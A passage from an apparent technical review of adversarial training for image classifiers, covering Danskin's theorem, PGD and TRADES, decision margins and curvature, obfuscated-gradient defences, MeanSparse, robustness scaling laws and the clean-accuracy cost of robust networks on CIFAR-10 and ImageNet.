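The theorem guarantees less when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues inferred that a step against the gradient at any one of them would still lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample. Suppose a network has two parameters, perturbations A and B do equal damage, and the gradient of the loss is (2, 1) under A and (−2, 1) under B. A step against A's gradient, in the direction (−2, −1), lowers the loss under A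 but raises it under B, so the worst-case loss goes up however small the step. A step in the direction (0, −1) lowers the loss under both.

Latorre and colleagues therefore combine the gradients from several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to text classifiers, describes it as a search for the weighted combination that gives the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, networks gained robustness faster early in training with this method than with PGD training, and training was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using averages over the batch). Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why.

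Ties between worst perturbations are less of a problem when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, as it is for a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss. Ilyas and colleagues use a version of the theorem in which the gradient at any worst perturbation is a subgradient. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but a small enough step brings the parameters closer to the minimum.

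### When the inner attack is imperfect

PGD usually finds a local maximum of the loss, not the worst perturbation in the whole budget. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the worst point in some smaller region, so the update lowers the loss against attacks confined to that region, but not necessarily against perturbations elsewhere in the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply here, but that training works well in practice. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges if each attack gets close enough to the maximum, and gives a criterion for checking whether it does.

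Adversarial training can fail completely if the attack used in training is poor. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images and 90.3% of clean ones, but its accuracy under PGD was zero. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so FGSM is then reasonable to train against.

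Even a perfect inner attack would maximise the loss, which is only a surrogate for the number of errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, and add that few people have studied the consequences. Suppose that the first of three classes is correct, and that one perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while another gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 0.80 for the second. An attack on the loss would choose the first, although only the second causes an error.

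*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that parameter gradients are larger and vary more in adversarial training than in standard training, which slows the usual optimiser.

Although the theory has gaps, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and the trained networks withstood attacks other than the one used in training.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

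For a linear classifier with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, no search is necessary. Call $y(w \cdot x + b)$ the score margin. It is positive when the classifier is right. As in the linearity account, the worst change within the budget shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b\big) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

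Every example's score margin falls by the same amount. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with this amount subtracted from each score margin. With the cross-entropy loss, it minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|}\Big).$$

This resembles regularisation with a penalty on the absolute weights, but the penalty is subtracted from the score margin inside the loss. Once an example's margin is much larger than the penalty, its loss is close to zero and the penalty hardly matters.

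### An example with two features

Suppose two equally common classes differ in two independent, normally distributed features. Feature 1 has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature 2 has means of 0.05 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1.

Feature 2 differs only slightly between the classes but is very reliable, because its class means are five standard deviations from zero. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for feature 1 and 0.05/0.0001 = 500 for feature 2. For an input from the positive class, the score $x_1 + 500x_2$ has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, so the classifier gets about one input in six million wrong.

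The attack lowers the score by 0.1 × (1 + 500) = 50.1, so the mean score for the positive class falls from 26 to −24.1. Only about one attacked input in a million is still classified correctly.

To find the best classifier under attack, we subtract ε from the size of each feature's class mean before computing the weights. This leaves feature 1 with a mean of 0.9. Feature 2 would have a mean of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so any positive weight on it helps the attacker. A negative weight would be worse, since it would reduce accuracy even on clean inputs. The best weight for feature 2 is therefore zero, and the classifier uses only the sign of feature 1. Its accuracy is 84.1% on clean inputs and 81.6% under attack.

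On a plot with feature 1 on the horizontal axis and feature 2 on the vertical, the standard boundary is an almost horizontal line through the origin. It separates the classes by their small difference in feature 2. The permitted changes to each input form a square around it that extends 0.1 either way along each axis, and most of these squares cross the line. The robust boundary is vertical. A typical positive input is 1 away from it, so its square does not reach it. The table shows the accuracy of boundaries at several angles between these two.

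| Weight on feature 2 (feature 1 = 1) | Angle of boundary from vertical | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (standard optimum) | 89.9° | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 88.9° | 99.9% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 87.1° | 97.5% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 84.3° | 93.2% | 65.5% |
| 1 | 45.0° | 85.3% | 80.2% |
| 0 (robust optimum) | 0° | 84.1% | 81.6% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes in the first few degrees of the boundary's rotation. Reducing the weight from 500 to 10 turns the boundary by less than six degrees but raises accuracy under attack from almost zero to 65.5%.

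The training loop reaches the vertical line by correcting the weight on feature 2 whenever it moves away from zero. While the weight is positive, the attack lowers feature 2 by 0.1 in positive inputs, which makes its mean in those inputs −0.05. Feature 2 then points to the wrong class on the attacked inputs, so the update reduces its weight. If an update takes the weight below zero, the attack instead raises feature 2 to a mean of 0.15, and the next updates push the weight back up. At exactly zero, all changes to feature 2 have the same effect on the loss, so the worst-case attack is not unique and Danskin's theorem does not guarantee a gradient.

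The result depends on the budget ε. If ε were 0.02, feature 2 would keep a mean of 0.03 after the subtraction, and the best classifier would still rely on it almost entirely, with over 99.9% accuracy both with and without an attack. Adversarial training removes a feature only when the attacker can reverse it, so feature 2 is non-robust at a budget of 0.1 but robust at 0.02.

### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' objective has no setting that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the error under attack into two parts:

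$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \Big].$$

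The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on an attacked version. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of this difference. It is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Lowering the second term pushes the boundary away from the image.

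The attack in TRADES searches for the point where the network's output differs most from its output on the clean image, regardless of the correct label. It starts from the image plus a little random noise, because at the image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero. The second term does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. For the same reason, it stabilises the output even around images that the network misclassifies, and only the first term corrects those mistakes.

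The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with inputs on a line, divided into stretches of length ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stretch. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack makes it worse. TRADES approaches the classifier that follows the labels as the weight goes to zero, and the one that gives a single label as the weight grows without limit. The example is more extreme than real image data because its true label changes within the attack budget, while Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes are much farther apart than the budget.

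Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, and on a small convolutional network for MNIST, with a budget of 0.1:

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

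On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only another six points and reduced clean accuracy by a further five. On MNIST, the weight hardly affected clean accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the task being easier.

These robust accuracies come from PGD with 20 or 40 steps, so a stronger attack might lower them. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES training is sometimes unstable and produces networks that look more robust than they are. It links this to a locally rugged loss surface.

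### Wider margins

Measuring the margin of a deep network requires an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. Most studies use DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image and takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation. It repeats this until the predicted class changes. The total change is an upper bound on the margin.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the average margin, or distance from an image to the decision boundary, during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In standard training, the margin jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the margin shrank equally for training and test images, even while the test error was still falling. With adversarial training,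 the average margin stayed relatively high throughout. Because the same architectures produced both patterns, Mickisch and colleagues also reject the idea that the networks were too small to combine good accuracy with wide margins.

Both kinds of training moved the boundary closer to the images that the network misclassified, which were already nearer to it than the correctly classified ones. This would be expected if training shifts the boundary towards putting the misclassified images on the correct side.

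Adversarial training can widen the margin but still leave it smaller than the attack budget. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to measure the margin in ResNet-18 networks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks had pushed the boundary back, but the average ℓ∞ distance from an image to the boundary was still smaller than the ε used in training.

### Which directions gain the most

Adversarial training increases the margin more in some directions than in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the margin separately for coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) and fine patterns (high frequencies). A standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet had small margins for coarse patterns and much larger ones for fine patterns. Adversarial training increased the fine-pattern margins most, although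 they were already far larger than the perturbations used in training.

To explain this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first showed that networks place boundaries only along features that help separate the classes. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 100-dimensional points in which a single direction determined the class and the rest was noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 when the attack could use any combination of the other 99 directions, and 102 when it could use only three random directions from those 99.

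They then removed the fine patterns from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images became almost insensitive to fine patterns, and its margins in those directions grew sharply, while its test accuracy was still 89.67%. Training an existing network on the filtered images for a few more passes had the same effect, so a network can quickly lose sensitivity to a feature that no longer helps it classify the training images.

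The two-feature example shows how a small training perturbation can have a large effect. Changing feature 2 by 0.052 is enough to move a typical input across the standard classifier's boundary, but no change to feature 2 moves it across the robust classifier's boundary. Training with a budget of 0.1 made the classifier stop using the feature, so the margin in that direction is infinite. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that adversarial training works the same way in deep networks, by shifting training images just enough to make the network insensitive to some directions. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, and may be why adversarially trained networks sometimes have less superposition.

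### A flatter loss surface

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied how the loss surface curves around an image. They trained standard ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN for another 20 and 10 passes, respectively, on DeepFool examples. Starting from trained networks helped separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training. Afterwards, the decision boundaries were flatter and farther from the images, and the loss was much less curved.

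They estimated curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away. The exact second derivative would have been misleading, because a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and bends only where they join.

Low curvature changes how hard the network is to attack and how much a better attack helps. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255:

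| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After training on DeepFool examples | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty steps of PGD reduced the standard network's accuracy far more than one gradient step did. After adversarial training, the gap between the two attacks was only about four percentage points, because the gradient at the starting image still showed which direction would raise the loss throughout the perturbation budget.

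Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived how curvature affects the margin. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the image, and ν its largest curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic and the gradient points in the most curved direction, the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network has length

$$\|r^*\|_2 = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

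With $c$ and $\|g\|_2$ both equal to 1, this length is close to 1 when the surface is almost flat, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. An upward-curving loss gets steeper as the attacker moves, so the attacker reaches the boundary sooner. The formula assumes that the gradient lies along the most curved direction, and otherwise gives only a lower limit. In the CIFAR-10 network, this alignment was partial before the extra training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.43, and strong afterwards, at 0.90. Two random directions would have a similarity of about 0.02.

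Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that robust networks are more linear around an image than standard ones, which seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The formula suggests that both can be partly right, since the margin also depends on the slope. When the loss is nearly linear, the margin is about $c/\|g\|_2$, so a network with a steep gradient is still easy to fool. Robustness requires a loss that rises slowly and does not steepen.

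One study tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it by training networks on clean images with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for an adversarially trained network and zero for a standard one. For a larger network, the figures were 41.4%, 45.8% and zero. The study calls the two methods comparable, but the gap of four to seven points suggests that curvature explains much but not all of what adversarial training does.

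A smooth surface is also a poor measure of a network's robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 and recorded each step of PGD attacks on 3,000 images per network. The average rise in loss and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first error distinguished these networks better. The study covers only one small architecture and one data set.

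### Gradients that point towards other classes

Displayed as an image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input looks like static for a standard network. For an adversarially trained network, it tends to follow the object's outlines, an effect that *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* tries to explain. Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients, the technique behind their transfer attack, to compare the standard and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet121. They report a clear difference in which parts of an image influenced the two versions, but they base this on a few representative images.

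How a gradient looks is hard to measure, so *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) measures its direction instead. For each image, it finds the closest wrong class and the nearest point that an image of that class could occupy, then measures how closely the gradient aligns with the direction to that point.

The two-feature example shows why training should improve this alignment. The gradient of a linear classifier's loss is parallel to its weight vector. The standard classifier's weight vector is (1, 500), which is almost perpendicular to the line between the two class means (cosine similarity 0.05). The robust classifier's weight vector is (1, 0), which is almost parallel to that line (cosine similarity 0.999), so an attacker who follows its gradient has to make the input look more like a typical member of the other class.

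### What a robust network learns on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was small enough for them to inspect its weights. Adversarial training had left only three of the 32 filters in its first layer in use, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters rescale the image and then set every pixel below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.5 and the budget is 0.3, an attacker can brighten a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, but the filter's output stays at zero, so the change never reaches the rest of the network.

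The final layer also made some classes harder to predict than others. Mądry and colleagues suggest that these classes are especially easy to attack, so the network learned to predict them less readily. When they built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image. Thresholding therefore helps the network resist attack, but it was not enough by itself.

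The trick also depends on the data. It works on MNIST because most pixels are almost black or almost white, whereas the pixels of a colour photograph take values across the whole range.

### The need for larger networks

A robust boundary has to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around each data point on the correct side. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions, where the boxes are squares. A straight line easily separates the points in their example but cuts through many of the squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to wind between them, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

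Their smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits with standard training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. As they doubled the network's size repeatedly, the loss on attacked images fell. On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary width | Standard | 92.7% | 0.8% |
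| Ordinary width | Against PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times as wide | Standard | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Ten times as wide | Against PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With adversarial training, the extra width added about eight points of clean accuracy but only two points of robust accuracy. In this comparison, the extra capacity mainly reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

A boundary can be nearly flat near each image and still have to turn many times to pass between them all. The need for a more complicated boundary is therefore consistent with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that robust boundaries are flatter. They examined the boundary close to individual images, while Mądry and colleagues described its path through the whole data set. Robustness does not always need a more complicated boundary, though. In the two-feature example, both boundaries are straight lines, and the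 robust classifier is simpler because it uses only one feature.

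## How robust do classifiers become, and how much ordinary accuracy do they lose?

The most robust networks classify about three quarters of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 8/255, up from about 44% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. They are only a few percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than standard networks of similar design, but the loss is larger on data sets with more classes.

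### Why adversarial training became the reference defence

In early 2018, several new defences appeared to match or beat adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine of them, all accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on hiding the gradient from the attacker. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen.

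Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the row unchanged and a slightly larger one flips a digit, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the steps were a smooth ramp. This gradient was inexact, but following it over many steps fooled the network on every image.

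Other defences clean up the image with some function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can pretend that $g$ does nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

If a defence alters the image at random, the gradient for one random alteration is unreliable for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many alterations. The table compares the accuracy some designers reported for their defences with the accuracy that remained after these attacks.

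| Defence | Data set | Reported accuracy under attack | After the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches or missing pixels | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more probable ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

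Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with the same budget, so adding thermometer encoding reduced robustness. The combined network had trained against its designers' weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no extra robustness.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, and the other trained on multi-step examples made against an earlier network and only one-step examples made against the network being trained. The second defence kept 15% accuracy at about half the usual budget, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70% at the same budget.

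Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- one-step attacks do better than many-step attacks;
- attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

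Mądry and colleagues had tested their network for all five signs of hidden gradients. But a defence can hide its gradients without showing any of these signs, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

Adversarial training earned its position by surviving attacks that its rivals did not. Even under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network kept about 44% accuracy.

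### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Most of the later progress came from larger networks and far more training images. Researchers at first added up to 50 million synthetic images from image generators to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million examples, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. The synthetic images came from a set of 300 million.

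| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | about 44% |
| WideResNet-70-16, record of early 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, record of late 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The last row comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified the finished network without retraining it. Just before each activation function, the method compares each value with the average for its channel (the output of one filter). If the value lies within a set fraction of a standard deviation of that average, the method replaces it with the average; otherwise, it leaves the value unchanged. The rationale is that small fluctuations around the average carry little information about the image,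 but an attacker can exploit them.

This step also hides gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, because the output no longer responds to small changes in the affected values. They therefore wrote an attack that penalises changes MeanSparse would block, and tested it on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the record holder. With a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, MeanSparse raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under ordinary 50-step PGD from 51.6% to 53.9%, and their attack reduced it to 53.6%. The gradient-free Square Attack also succeeded less often with MeanSparse than without it.

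The improvement is therefore probably real. But 75.28% is less certain than the figures for ordinary networks, because Amini and colleagues did not run the special attack on the record-setting network. MeanSparse also cannot replace adversarial training, since a standard ResNet-18 with MeanSparse still had almost no accuracy at 4/255.

Sources also disagree about which network leads RobustBench. *VanillaBench* names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

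### ImageNet and other tests

Amini and colleagues applied the same modification to leading networks in three other tests:

| Test | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, before MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 62.1% |

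The ImageNet network is Swin-L, a large transformer. In 2021, Bai and colleagues' best adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 35.5% accuracy at the same budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for four robust ImageNet networks on 1,000 images: 42.2% for ResNet-101, 49.7% for the transformer ViT-B, 60.1% for the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L. ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and far fewer parameters than ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, so these figures do not isolate the effect of architecture.

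The 62.3% is for Swin-L without MeanSparse, but Amini and colleagues report 59.6% for what appears to be the same network. With only 1,000 images, chance alone can shift the result by two or three points, as much as MeanSparse added, so small differences between studies mean little.

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) go further and treat PGD and AutoAttack results only as reference points, not as definitive measures of a network's robustness.

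### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem of adversarial vulnerability. They adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied image quality, using seven sets of images with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.5 down to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value is better.

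They then fitted a formula for the loss $L$ on attacked test images, given $N$ parameters and $D$ training images:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

$$B = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The term with $N$ shrinks as the network grows, and the term with $D$ shrinks as the training set grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network and training set become, and only better images can lower it. The researchers fitted most of the constants to 40 training runs on the best images, then fitted the two FID exponents to runs on three other image sets. The formula predicted the losses well on two sets left out of the fit.

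A straight line converts the loss to accuracy under PGD, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

For a network the size of their record holder, with 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The predicted accuracy is about 74%, close to what they measured. Most of the predicted loss is in $E$, so scaling up would reduce it only a little. With unlimited parameters and images of the same quality, accuracy would rise only to about 84%. With perfect images as well, $L$ would be 0.48 and accuracy about 90%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

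The small exponents also mean that halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people on this test would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly a billion times the compute used to train their record network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

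The formula was still useful for planning. It implies that the network and the training set should grow at roughly the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters.

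The plateau is much less certain than these predictions, because it is more than 15 points above the accuracy of any network the researchers trained. It assumes that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds far outside the range where they fitted it. It also depends on the choice of formula, since another that fits the runs about as well has a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy on the same line. All the runs used one family of convolutional networks, one data set and one training method, so a better method could have a different limit.

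### Do attacked images still show their labelled class?

A limit below 100% could also arise if some permitted perturbations change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions without a time limit and marked each answer as high or low confidence. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

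On average, the people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. If they also got right the other 7,371 attacked images, which the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. For example, an attacked image of a horse could look like a dog. Other invalid images no longer clearly showed anything. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

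Earlier experiments had found only small effects of adversarial perturbations on people. This attack probably had a larger effect because it targeted a robust network, whose gradients point towards other classes, so the perturbation adds visible traits of another animal or vehicle. The images are also only 32 pixels wide, so people have little other detail to go by.

The study shows that a budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the class on CIFAR-10, but the 10% figure is a rough estimate. The three labellers belonged to the team that had predicted the plateau. They also mislabelled roughly one in ten of these images before the attack, so perhaps a third of the human errors were unrelated to the attack.

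Bartoldson and colleagues note that their estimate for people matches the plateau from the formula. This may be a coincidence, since no term in the formula represents human vision. A higher score is also possible in principle, despite the invalid images, because real CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart. A classifier could therefore give every attacked image its original label, even where people see something else, which would raise its benchmark score but make it agree with people less often.

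### How much clean accuracy do robust networks lose?

*VanillaBench* measures the loss in ordinary accuracy for all 186 models in four RobustBench rankings, comparing each model's ordinary accuracy with the published accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched standard network | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best standard network |
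|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The gap to the best standard network overstates the accuracy lost through adversarial training, because that network often has a better architecture or much more training data. The matched comparison is fairer, but 94 of its 184 matches are approximate. For example, *VanillaBench* uses the accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 in place of that of WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100, only ten of the 38 matches are exact, and using those alone reduces the average gap by more than three points. All the ImageNet matches are exact.

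Even when a robust network and a standard network have the same architecture, their training data may differ. Many of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra synthetic images that were not used to train the standard ones. A standard network trained on the same images might be more accurate still, in which case the loss of ordinary accuracy is larger than the table shows.

Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. The tables are more credible because they match the accuracies other papers report for the same networks.

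The averages include models from as early as 2018, and recent models lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ budget average 93.7% clean accuracy, about six points above the average for all 98. On ImageNet, the top ten average 77.9%, compared with 73.1% for all 30. Two robust models are more accurate than their matched standard networks, each by 0.4 points.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that all errors are equally harmful and that a standard network fails on every attacked image. The average CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ ranking loses 7.6 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 53.4 points on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors than the standard network only if attackers alter more than about 12% of the inputs. For the MeanSparse record holder, compared with its approximate match at 95.3% clean accuracy,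 the threshold is about 2%.

### Data that force a trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, even with unlimited training examples. Their example has two equally common classes, $y = \pm 1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and many weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

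Suppose $p$ is 95%, η is 0.1 and there are 1,000 weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, while one that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time.

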